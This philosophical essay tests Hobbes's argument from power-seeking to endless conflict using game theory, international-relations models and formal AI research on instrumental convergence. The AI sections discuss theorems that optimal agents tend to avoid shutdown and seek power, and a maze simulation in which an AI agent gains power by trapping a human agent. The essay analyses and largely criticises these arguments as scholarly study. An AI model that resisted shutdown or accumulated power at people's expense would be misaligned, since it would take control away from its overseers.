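# Does the pursuit of power lead to endless conflict? Hobbesian competition and models of arms races

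## What is the argument from power to endless war?

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) was an English philosopher whose main concern was how people can live together without sliding into civil war. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes*, he thought people must choose between obeying a sovereign, meaning a person or group with the final say on every social and political question, and living in a general insecurity that closely resembles civil war. In *Leviathan* (1651), his main political work, Hobbes refers in passing to "our present civil war".

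Hobbes called life without a sovereign the state of nature. A more modern word is anarchy, a situation in which no authority can enforce promises or protect property. He claimed that agents who seek power under anarchy, for ordinary reasons, end up in a war of all against all that does not end on its own. The agents need not be wicked. Scholars once commonly read Hobbes as a psychological egoist, someone who thinks people act only from self-interest, but that reading is now out of favour, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*.

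In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes doubts that the whole world was ever in this condition of war at once. He points to the peoples of America, whose life he describes crudely, to societies that have collapsed into civil war, and to kings, who have nobody above them and keep forts, guns and spies along each other's frontiers. He also asks sceptical readers why they lock their doors at night, and their chests even inside their own houses, when there are laws and officers to punish thieves. The case of kings is the most useful for generalising the argument to any set of agents with no one over them, because it does not depend on any story about early human life.

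### Why a moderate person wants more power

In chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines a person's power as "his present means; to obtain some future apparent good". Some power is natural, such as strength, prudence or eloquence. The rest he calls instrumental, such as riches, reputation, friends and luck, which people gain through their natural gifts or by fortune and then use to gain more. The definition leaves open what the future good is. This fits Hobbes's remark in the Introduction that desire, fear and hope are the same in everyone, while the objects of these passions vary with constitution and upbringing. People with different goals, such as a composer and a conqueror, can both use money and allies.

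Power also compounds, and Hobbes compares it to a heavy body that moves faster the further it goes. A reputation for power attracts people who need protection, and their support adds to that power. Friends and servants count as power because they are "strengths united", and the greatest human power is the combined strength of many people at the disposal of one. Honour, for Hobbes, is the recognition of power, so admiring someone's wit is a way of rating his power. He makes an exception for riches without generosity, which do not protect their owner and only make him a target, so means can invite an attack as well as deter one.

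In chapter 11, *Of the Difference of Manners*, Hobbes attributes to people in general "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power", which stops only when they die. He says that even someone who is content with a moderate amount of power, and expects no greater pleasure from having more, needs more because he cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what he has. For this reason, even kings, who have the most power, try to secure it through laws at home and wars abroad.

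In the same chapter, Hobbes also denies that there is any final good in which a mind could rest. He describes happiness as a steady progress from one desire to the next, and says people want to secure the way to their future desires, whatever those turn out to be. In an earlier work, *The Elements of Law*, he adds that comparison with others also drives people. Those who reach the top in one kind of power take up another, as long as they think they are behind anyone in anything. His examples are Nero, who took to music and poetry, and Commodus, who took to fighting as a gladiator.

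A person driven by insecurity would stop acquiring more if someone could guarantee his holdings, but a person driven by comparison would continue, because the guarantee would not improve his rank. The argument is stronger when it rests on insecurity, because it then assumes less about human nature. It requires only that people will have wants in the future and that nobody protects their means of satisfying them.

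### Equality and the three causes of quarrel

Hobbes opens chapter 13 of *Leviathan* by claiming that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but the differences are too small to make anyone safe, since the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others in the same danger. In *De Cive*, he defines equals as people who can do equal things to each other, and says that the greatest thing one person can do to another is kill him. This equality gives everyone some hope of getting what he wants, so everyone competes.

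From here Hobbes derives three causes of quarrel: competition, diffidence and glory.

Competition makes people attack for gain. When two people want the same thing and can neither enjoy it in common nor divide it, they become enemies. In *De Cive*, Hobbes calls this the most frequent reason for wanting to hurt others. In *Leviathan*, his example is someone who plants, builds on or owns a good piece of land. Others will probably come with combined forces to take his harvest, and perhaps his life or liberty too. The invader then faces the same danger from the next party.

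Diffidence, an old word for distrust, makes people attack for safety. Hobbes argues that if I cannot trust those around me, my most reasonable protection is "anticipation", which means mastering as many people as I can, by force or trickery, until no one is left who could threaten me. Some people, whom we can call dominators, enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their security requires. Others, the moderates, would gladly live at ease within modest bounds. But Hobbes claims that moderates who only defend themselves will not last long, so they have to expand too. An observer who watched only their behaviour might be unable to tell moderates from dominators.

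The third cause, glory, makes people attack for reputation, over what Hobbes calls trifles, such as a word, a smile or a difference of opinion. Pomona College's *The State of Nature*, a set of course notes on Hobbes, suggests a way to connect glory to the other causes. Someone known for defending his honour looks powerful, and looking powerful attracts allies, who add to his power. On this reading, being quick to take offence helps a person gain power, especially where there are no courts.

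The same notes explain how distrust can lead two people who both want peace to fight. You suspect that I fear an attack from you, and we both know that surprise greatly improves the odds of winning. So you have to consider attacking first, if only to prevent a mistaken attack by me, and I can reason the same way about you. Pomona College's notes then question whether distrust can cause conflict on its own. If nobody had anything to gain from fighting, there would be little reason to fear anybody, so distrust seems to presuppose competition. That seems right as far as it goes, but the possibility that the other person is a dominator would create distrust as well as an actual quarrel over land would.

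In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, Hobbes explains why people in the state of nature cannot simply agree to leave each other alone. If two people each promise to do something later, any reasonable suspicion voids the deal, because whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, and "does but betray himselfe to his enemy". Hobbes thinks some promises do bind under anarchy. A prisoner who has promised a ransom in return for his life must pay it, since he has already received his side of the bargain. Hobbes considers two substitutes for a sovereign, fear of God and pride in keeping one's word. He judges that such pride is too rare to count on, and that people usually fear God less than they fear other men. He concludes in chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, that "covenants, without the sword, are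 but words".

### The argument in numbered form

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. Rational agents seek power, whatever else they want.
2. What counts is how an agent's power compares with the power of others.
3. No authority enforces promises.
4. Arming or striking first is then each agent's best reply to the others, meaning the choice that serves it best given what they do.
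5. Nothing inside the situation brings this to an end.

Therefore conflict between such agents is endless.

Premise 1 summarizes chapters 10 and 11. It does not imply endless conflict on its own. If power were like literacy, which one person can gain without anyone else losing it, agents could all seek it and still get along.

Premise 2 introduces the rivalry. Hobbes states it most plainly in *The Elements of Law*, where he says that because one man's power resists and hinders another's, power is simply "the excess of the power of one above that of another". Equal powers, when opposed, destroy each other. The definition in *Leviathan* has no such clause, and combining the two books calls for some caution, because Field (2014), in the *Journal of the History of Philosophy*, argues that Hobbes's concept of political power changed between his early and later works. *Leviathan* does treat safety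 as comparative, however. In chapter 17 Hobbes says that no fixed number of people is enough for a group to feel safe, because the number needed depends on the enemy they fear. This claim is weaker than the one in the *Elements*, because it allows other goods that power brings, such as food or medicine, to be worth having however much the neighbours own.

Premise 3 describes the situation rather than the agents. Premise 4 is an inference from the earlier premises, and it is the step that takes the argument from rivalry to violence. Its "or" is suspect because it groups together responses to distrust that have very different consequences, such as building a wall and burning down a neighbour's house, and an argument for one is not by itself an argument for the other.

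Premise 5 has the most complicated relation to what Hobbes wrote. In *De Cive*, he calls the war "perpetuall in its own nature" because no victory can end it among equals. The conqueror is in as much danger as anyone, and it would be a miracle if even the strongest lived to old age. But if one party pulls far enough ahead of the others, the war can end in its rule. Hobbes describes conquerors forcing the conquered to serve them in the same chapter, and in chapter 17 of *Leviathan* he lists force as one of two ways in which a sovereign comes to power. The other is agreement. Hobbes says that some passions, including fear of death and desire for a comfortable life, incline people to peace, and that reason suggests terms on which they could agree. Each person then gives up the right of governing himself to a common sovereign, on condition that the others do so too. It is hard to see how anybody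 takes the first step into that agreement if whoever performs first puts himself at the others' mercy. But whether the war ends by force or by agreement, it ends because an authority has been created and premise 3 no longer holds. Premise 5 is only that the conflict goes on while there is no authority.

### What "endless conflict" could mean

The conclusion has at least three readings, and they are far apart in strength.

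The most literal meaning of endless war is that everyone is always fighting someone. Hobbes explicitly does not mean this. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, he says war is a stretch of time in which people's will to fight is well enough known, much as foul weather is an inclination to rain over many days and not just one or two showers.

On a second reading, endless war means permanent armed readiness, and this is the reading that Hobbes's definition supports. Kings who keep guns on their frontiers are in "a posture of war" even in a year without fighting. Surprisingly, endless war in this sense is compatible with prosperity. The miseries Hobbes lists, with no farming, no trade, no arts and a life that is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short", are those of individuals without a government. He says the subjects of armed kings escape them because the kings protect their subjects' industry.

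Endless conflict can also mean recurring wars, where peace sometimes holds for long periods but never lasts. In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes people who unite against a foreign enemy, win, and then "fall again into a war amongst themselves" once they no longer have a common enemy or no longer agree on who the enemy is.

The distinction matters because different evidence bears on each reading. One peaceful decade would refute constant fighting but not the other two readings. Rivals who stay armed for a century without a war would count against recurring wars and in favour of armed readiness. But Hobbes counts as war all time in which there is "no assurance to the contrary", and he thinks that only a common power can give assurance. The armed readiness reading therefore risks making anarchy war more or less by definition, with hardly any need for premises 1, 2 and 4. It is a claim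 about the world only if we take readiness to mean visible things that cost money, such as forts, garrisons and spies.

### Games, best replies and equilibrium

Most modern tests of the argument use game theory. The 2006 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes the subject as the study of how rational players' interactions produce outcomes that none of them may have intended, which is very nearly what Hobbes was trying to explain.

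A game in this sense has players, choices for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A best reply is the choice that gives a player its highest payoff, given what the others do. A dominant strategy is a choice that is a best reply whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Nash's work in the 1950s also extended game theory beyond zero-sum games, in which one player gains only at another's expense. The field's founders, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, had confined themselves to zero-sum games, according to an earlier version of the Stanford entry. The wider field suits Hobbes better because his case for a sovereign assumes that the players all prefer peace to war, which is impossible in a two-player zero-sum game.

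Three games recur in discussions of anarchy. In each, two players each choose peace or attack without knowing the other's choice. The first number in a cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's. Higher numbers are better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Peace | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Attack | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the column player keeps the peace, the row player gets 4 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If the column player attacks, the row player gets 2 by attacking and 1 by keeping the peace. Attacking is therefore the row player's dominant strategy, and the column player is in the same position, so mutual attack is the only Nash equilibrium. Both would be better off with mutual peace, at 3 each, but a player who switches to peace alone drops from 2 to 1, which is Hobbes's point about performing first. Pomona College's notes use a table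 with the same ranking of outcomes to illustrate diffidence, and they describe the sovereign as a change in the payoffs. For example, if a sovereign fines every attacker 2 points, attacking yields 2 against a peaceful player and 0 against an attacker, while peace still yields 3 and 1, so peace becomes the dominant strategy.

| Assurance game | Peace | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
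| Attack | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that mutual peace is now worth more than a successful attack on a peaceful player. Peace is the best reply to peace (4 against 3) and attack is the best reply to attack (2 against 1), so neither choice is dominant. Mutual peace and mutual attack are both Nash equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. If the payoffs are amounts and not just rankings, a player does better by keeping the peace when the other is more likely than not to keep it too. The game is also known as the stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag only together.

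| Chicken | Peace | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Attack | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Here mutual attack is the worst outcome for both. Each player does best to attack if the other stays peaceful (4 against 3) and to stay peaceful if the other attacks (2 against 1). There are therefore two equilibria in which one player attacks and the other yields, and each player prefers to be the attacker. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. With these payoffs, each attacks half the time, so the chance of mutual attack is one in four.

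*Game Theory*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, notes that when a game has several equilibria, players may not be able to work out from rationality alone what to expect of each other. Those expectations can determine whether premise 4 holds. The premise is always true in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the assurance game it is true only of a player who expects an attack, and in chicken only of one who expects the other side to give way. Premise 5 also depends on the game. Mutual attack sustains itself in the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, since nobody gains by stopping alone, but in the assurance game peace also sustains itself once both sides expect it. Readers of Hobbes disagree about which of the three games he was describing. Each table covers a single encounter, so it doesn't show what the same two players would do if they expected to meet again.

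## Do rational agents seek power, and must one agent's gain be another's loss?

Hobbes based premise 1 on insecurity. Writers on artificial intelligence have made a more general case for it. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives", tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which isn't limited to machines. It holds that some means raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals (the things an agent wants for their own sake) in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue those means. Bostrom's candidates are survival, keeping one's goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

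The thesis covers modest goals as well as grand ones. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Like Hobbes's moderate, it never has enough, although it has no neighbours to fear. But it would keep acquiring resources only if it didn't have to give up anything it values to get them. Bostrom adds that agents competing with others of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile, and that strategic considerations could qualify his examples in important ways. His boldest claims are about an agent with no serious rivals, unlike anyone in Hobbes's state of nature.

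### Power as an average over goals

Suppose an agent has to choose between two paths. The left path leads to a single outcome, and the right path lets the agent pick one of three others. We know nothing about what the agent wants, so we draw a value for each of the four outcomes independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so the right path is best for three quarters of possible goals. An agent that goes left gets 1/2 on average, while one that goes right gets the largest of three draws. The chance that all three fall below x is x³, so the average of the largest is the integral of x · 3x² from 0 to 1, which is 3/4.

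The share of goals would be 3/4 under any method of drawing values that treats the outcomes alike and avoids ties, but the average of 3/4 depends on the uniform draw. If nearly every outcome were worth close to 1, the right path would still be best for three quarters of goals, but the agent would have little reason to give anything up for it.

Alexander Turner and colleagues made an average of this kind their definition of power in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each one, and it discounts a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step it has to wait. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives their formula for the power of an agent in state s:

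Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the total discounted reward from the best plan available at s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and the average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because it doesn't reflect the agent's ability to shape the future. The fraction in front stops the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the agent stays permanently in whichever of the example's four outcomes it reaches, the formula gives 3/4 for the right path and 1/2 for the left, whatever the discount.

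They then prove that a state with more options has at least as much power on most reward functions, and that moving towards more options tends to be optimal. "Most" is counted over the ways of shuffling any given set of rewards among the states. For example, there are 24 ways to assign four different values to the four outcomes above, and 18 of them put the highest value on the right. An agent that has shut down can reach only one state, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

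This is close to Hobbes's definition of power, except that it averages over goals where Hobbes refers to an unspecified future good. One objection is that it makes premise 1 trivially true. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who points out that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without drawbacks, then of course it is useful. This objection only partly applies to the example, because an agent that wants the left-hand outcome gains nothing from the choice on the right. But the example leaves out drawbacks, and most real power has them.

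### When nobody can say which option gives more power

Tarsney examines how much of the thesis holds under fewer assumptions. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and maximizes its expected utility. It has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over final outcomes (lotteries). He assumes little about its goals. Before we learn anything about the agent, we have no reason to expect it to prefer any particular outcome to another, and we rule out no pattern of values except indifference between all outcomes.

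Part of the thesis survives. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it. If it widens the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Tarsney suggests that money and energy come close to this, though he admits that this is a considerable idealization. Survival fits better, because a dead agent has only one lottery left, and a living agent could usually get the same one by doing nothing. This helps Hobbes's argument, which depends most on survival.

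But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney gives a general construction for such choices. In the version with four outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. The table shows the best expected value each option offers two kinds of agent.

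| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. If we draw the values uniformly, as before, both options average exactly 0.6, so averaging over goals ranks them equally even though almost every agent prefers one or the other. Tarsney proves that when we know so little about agents' goals, no complete ranking of situations by power can predict their choices.

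Hobbes's two kinds of people differ similarly. A moderate who would be happy with most lives, as long as nobody kills him, resembles the easy-to-please agent and has good reason to build a wall. Someone who cares only about a throne resembles the hard-to-please agent and might prefer an army. Both seek power, but they don't necessarily seek the same things or come into conflict.

The prediction that rational agents will seek power is better when absolute power is nearly within reach. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximizer prefers any other situation to it, and a close approximation is nearly as attractive. Agents with a good chance of attaining it will be tempted unless their prospects are already very good or the attempt requires a very large sacrifice. Tarsney thinks convergence may have relatively little predictive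 value where even the strongest agents cannot hope for anything like absolute power, and where pursuing power is risky and rules out a quiet private life.

Hobbes's claim that people are roughly equal puts the state of nature in this second kind of world. Suppose an agent values the best outcome on the right-hand path at 0.8, the left-hand outcome at 0.5 and violent death at 0. If the right-hand path carries a risk of violent death, the agent goes right only if that risk is below 37.5 percent. Rough equality raises the risk, so it weakens the purely instrumental case for expansion. Hobbes can answer that the left-hand path isn't safe either, but that answer depends on how the neighbours behave and not just on the usefulness of power.

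### From usefulness to harm

An agent may find power useful but not pursue it, or pursue it but not at other people's expense. Thorstad argues that many writers simply assume agents will pursue power because it is useful to them. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

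Thorstad criticizes an argument about AI that requires a very strong claim, that many agents would probably pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Premise 1 requires only the much weaker claim that agents seek power to some extent. Some of his objections therefore weaken Hobbes's argument more than others.

The most direct objection to inferring that agents will pursue power because it is useful concerns the counting of goals. Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady at a street crossing. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to his options would increase the number of shuffles that favour crime, but it would not make him any more likely to be a criminal. A defender can reply that counting is a way for an observer to form expectations about an agent whose goals are unknown,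 which is how Tarsney uses it, and was never meant to describe the agent's psychology. But observers usually know something about an agent's goals, and Tarsney concedes that he has not argued that real agents' goals are anything close to random. Turner has also come to doubt that his results bear on real AI systems. In a May 2023 note on his post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, he calls the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the project of getting AI systems to want what people want them to want, because reward functions are not goals and real systems do not behave optimally.

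Another weakness of counting is that the answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. With enough states in Dreamland, Turner's theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal. Similarly, if we split the left-hand outcome of the two paths into ten barely different versions and draw a separate value for each, the left path becomes best for 10 out of every 13 goals. The natural reply is that a sensible agent would value ten near-copies almost equally. Thorstad has sympathy for this reply, but he points out that accepting it means giving up on counting, including the counting that favoured avoiding shutdown. This objection seems right, because a count of outcomes means something only if we know which differences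 the agent cares about, and to know that we must already know something about its goals.

An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), adds objections about the agents themselves. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents, though designers choose goals with some care. The agent in these models is also clever enough to overpower humanity, but the models leave out any grasp of the reasons against doing so. Bostrom would answer the last point with his orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. An agent could understand perfectly well that something is wrong and not care. Thorstad responds that such indifference is possible but that someone has to argue for it. Tarsney considers agents that intrinsically dislike seeking power, and suggests that an agent we know nothing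 about is no more likely to dislike it than to like it. The dislike would make predictions of power-seeking less certain without reversing them.

Hobbes's people have no designer, and we know some of their goals, since most of them fear death and want comfort. Scruples are a more serious problem for him, because many people have them. His argument still holds because scrupulous people cannot be sure that others are scrupulous too, and so need some means of defence. Some people may also want power for its own sake, and competition may remove those who do not want it, but neither follows from the usefulness of power.

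The step from seeking power to harming others has the weakest support. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open, and then conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Thorstad objects that they offer little argument for the conjecture. He cites Gallow, who argues that disempowering others might close off options, since it could leave fewer agents to interact with. But a neighbour who might stop you also closes off options. Whether an agent gains more by working with a neighbour or by removing it depends on how far one agent's power limits another's, which is the subject of premise 2.

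### Absolute and relative power

An agent's absolute power is what it can bring about given how everyone else will behave. Its relative power is how that compares with what others can bring about. Premise 2 is that relative power is what counts.

Tarsney gives a counterexample to the claim that one agent's power must come at another's expense. A group of friends are ordering a pizza, and whatever toppings anyone asks for, the rest will agree. Each of them can get any pizza with certainty, so they all have complete power over the order. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and will not defer to each other, since I can then get my way only if you cannot prevent it. He leaves a formal treatment of this for later work.

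There is a formal result for the extreme case of constant-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total (zero, in a zero-sum game). In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos defines a player's power as the best average payoff it could get across its possible goals while the other players' strategies stay fixed. In these games, the players' powers add up to at least the fixed total, and equal it only at a Nash equilibrium.

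In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If both always show heads, the player who wants a match already gets 1, and the other could get 1 by switching to tails, so their powers add up to 2, although their payoffs add up to 0. The extra 2 comes from the second player's mistake, which the first player is exploiting and the second could correct. If both toss their coins at random, neither can average more than 0 whatever it does, so their total power falls to 0. A player who improves its own strategy does not gain power in this sense, but it stops the other player from exploiting its mistakes. Stavrianos suggests that power grows scarcer as agents become smarter.

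One commenter on the post found the theorem obvious, because in such a game not everyone can win. More importantly, the theorem depends on the fixed total, which the games in the previous section don't have. In those games each player has only one goal, so its power in Stavrianos's sense is its best available payoff against the other's choice. In the assurance game, this is 2 for each player when both attack and 4 for each when both keep the peace. Moving from war to peace therefore doubles both players' power, and the peace is a Nash equilibrium, so skilful play need not make power scarce. Stavrianos treats the constant-sum case as one end of a spectrum and suspects that total power is greatest at the other end, where all the players have identical rewards.

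The presence of other agents also weakens the link between power and options, because an agent can do better by giving up an option. In the discussion under the post, Turner mentions a driver in a game of chicken who tears off the steering wheel, which forces the other driver to swerve. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who visibly gives up the option of peace gets 4, compared with an average of 2.5 when both players choose at random. Turner found the problem intriguing but outside the scope of the post.

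### Two agents with unrelated goals

Most real agents are somewhere between friends ordering a pizza and opponents in a constant-sum game. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, simulated a case in the middle, where two agents with statistically independent goals move around a maze of 31 cells. One agent, which stands for a human, first learns how best to pursue each of many randomly generated goals when alone. The experimenters then freeze its behaviour and let the second agent, which stands for a powerful AI, learn its own best response. Finally, they calculate each agent's power for every combination of positions, using a version of Turner's definition, and check whether positions that give one agent more power also give the other more.

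The experiment used short-sighted agents (a discount factor of 0.1) and far-sighted agents (0.99). In half of the runs, the two agents could occupy the same cell, and in the other half they could not, so one could block the other. The table gives the correlation between the two agents' power.

| Agents | Can share a cell | Cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

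All four correlations are negative, so positions that gave one agent more power tended to give the other less, even though their goals were unrelated. For example, with short-sighted agents that could share a cell, the human agent's power fell from 0.680 to 0.653 when the AI agent stood at a junction instead of in a corridor.

Blocking reduced conflict between short-sighted agents but increased it between far-sighted ones. Short-sighted agents both lost power when they stood next to each other, so they had a common interest in keeping apart. When the agents were far-sighted, the AI agent could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor, and it had the most power in the positions that let it do so. Signs of this option appeared fairly abruptly once the discount factor rose above about 0.9, which surprised the experimenters.

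The results support premise 2 less than they may seem to. The human agent learned its behaviour alone and could not adapt when the AI agent arrived, so the contest was unequal by design. The correlations describe conflicting interests and do not show that either agent attacked the other. When the agents could share cells, neither could restrict the other's movements, so the conflict must have come from their goals. Each goal assigned values to the positions of both agents together, so the human agent had preferences about where the AI agent should stand, and the AI agent had no reason to go there. Agents with unrelated goals that concerned only their own positions would have no such conflict. The blocking runs are closer to Hobbes, since one agent could physically stop the other, and they suggest that planning ahead can make blocking more tempting.

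### When a rival's gain is a threat

Scholars of international relations have debated premise 2 by asking whether a state entering a trade deal or treaty cares about how much it gains or about whether it gains more than its partner. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, Joseph Grieco (1988) argued that states under anarchy may turn down profitable deals when the partner would profit more, because the partner could later become an enemy. He wrote a state's utility as U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is the partner's payoff and k measures how much the gap matters to the state. Suppose a trade deal is worth 5 to state A and 8 to state B. If k is 0.5, A's utility from the deal is 3.5 and it signs. If k is 2, its utility is −1 and it refuses. Grieco expected k to be higher towards a long-standing adversary than towards an ally.

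The formula describes the concern but not its source. Robert Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, derived the concern from states' circumstances. The states in his model care only about their own absolute welfare, but a state that gains more now may be able to use the advantage in a war later.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the cost of force matters. A and B each hold half of a territory worth 100. A war would give the winner all of it, would cost each side some amount c, and at present either side would win with probability 1/2. Attacking would therefore bring 50 − c, which is worse than keeping 50. Now suppose the trade deal raises B's chance of winning to 60 percent. Attacking would bring B 60 − c, so B attacks if c is less than 10. If war costs 15, A can sign and keep its gain of 5. If war costs 5, signing invites an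 attack that leaves A with an expected 35 instead of 50, and the gain from trade doesn't cover the loss. A refuses, although it has no interest in B's wealth for its own sake. (The example ignores the possibility that A could buy B off with a piece of the territory.)

Powell's version fits the half of Hobbes's psychology that deals with insecurity, while Grieco's formula could also describe people like Nero who cannot bear to be behind. A rise in the cost of attack removes the insecurity but leaves the hatred of being behind as strong as before.

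Duncan Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that concern with relative gains obstructs cooperation mainly when there are only two states. Suppose two states can each gain 1 from a deal, and one of them cares only about the difference between its own gain and the average gain of all the others. If they are the only states, the deal is worth nothing to that state, since 1 − 1 = 0. With three states, the other two gain 1/2 on average, so the deal is worth 1/2. With ten, it is worth 8/9. A state can also lose by staying out. If one state in a group of three refuses to deal while the other two make a deal, it falls behind them by 1.

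Averages can mislead, though, if only one of the other nine states is able to invade. That neighbour's gain is then the one that matters, and the calculation for two states applies again, however many others there are. The state has to worry about the neighbour's gains to the extent that the neighbour could attack without losing more than it would win.

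## Is admiring intelligence a way of valuing power?

Fear of a stronger neighbour is one reason to care about relative power. Another is the wish to be admired, and intelligence is among the things people admire most. If admiring intelligence is a way of valuing power, premise 1 applies even to people who say they have no interest in power, such as a mathematician who only wants to be a better mathematician.

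### Hobbes on wit and honour

Hobbes thinks that honouring someone means rating his power highly, and in *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness* he compares this rating to a price. A man is worth whatever others would give for the use of his power, which depends on what they need. A good general is worth a lot in wartime and less in peacetime, and the reverse is true of a learned and honest judge. Listening to someone's advice honours him because it shows that we think him wise, eloquent or witty, while falling asleep as he talks dishonours him.

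Honouring someone in this sense doesn't mean approving of him, because a great and difficult action is a sign of power whether it is just or unjust. Hobbes mentions a hymn that praises Mercury for inventing music at noon on the day he was born and stealing Apollo's cattle before night. Not all learning brings honour, however. Hobbes calls the sciences "small power" because only people who know a science well can recognize it in someone else. When mathematics makes a fortress or an engine possible, the public credits the craftsman who built it.

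In chapter 8 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes adds that people prize wit by comparison: "if all things were equal in all men, nothing would be prized." He defines natural wit as quick imagination together with steady direction towards some end. He also thinks the desire for power makes people clever. In his account, thoughts serve desires as "scouts, and spies" that look for a way to the things desired, so someone with weak desires has a dull mind. The desires that matter most are for power, riches, knowledge and honour, and he says the last three are only kinds of power.

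Both claims go too far. If everyone in a town could set a broken bone, nobody would pay much for a bonesetter or praise one, but the town would still be better off than one where nobody could. Comparison affects the price of an ability more than its usefulness. Some people also think hard about prime numbers out of curiosity rather than a desire for power. Hobbes can include them only by counting knowledge as a kind of power, which makes it trivial to say that everyone with a lively mind wants power.

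### An argument from two definitions

A modern version of the argument does without Hobbes's psychology and relies on definitions.

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.
2. Power is the means to achieve goals.
3. So intelligence is a form of power.
4. So anyone who admires intelligence values power.

The definition of intelligence comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who collected some 70 informal definitions before proposing their own. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they rejected the suggestion that a definition should mention limited resources, because they considered such a mention either superfluous or wrong. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) lists their definition as one of several.

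Legg and Hutter also gave the definition a mathematical form, which *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) explains. The intelligence of an agent π is a weighted sum of its results in every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate:

Intelligence(π) = sum over all μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect in the environment μ, capped at, say, 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count for more.

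Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that gets the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing elsewhere scores 0.5. A generalist that gets 0.6 in all three scores 0.525. A specialist that gets the full reward in only the most complex environment scores 0.125. The real measure covers infinitely many environments, and nobody can apply it directly to a person or machine.

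Turner's measure of power rates an agent's position across a range of goals, assuming the agent follows the best plan for each. Legg and Hutter measure how well the agent itself performs across a range of environments. A beginner at chess who starts with an extra queen has the better position, but a grandmaster opponent has more ability, and the result depends on both. An agent can therefore have a great deal of intelligence and little power, or the reverse. Step 3 is true only if "a form of power" means one of the things that help an agent get what it wants.

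### Stalin and the steam engine

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once gave almost the same definition of intelligence in conversation. The other person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) accepts the objection and adds that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He grants that such people are competent and clever, but concludes that he had really defined power.

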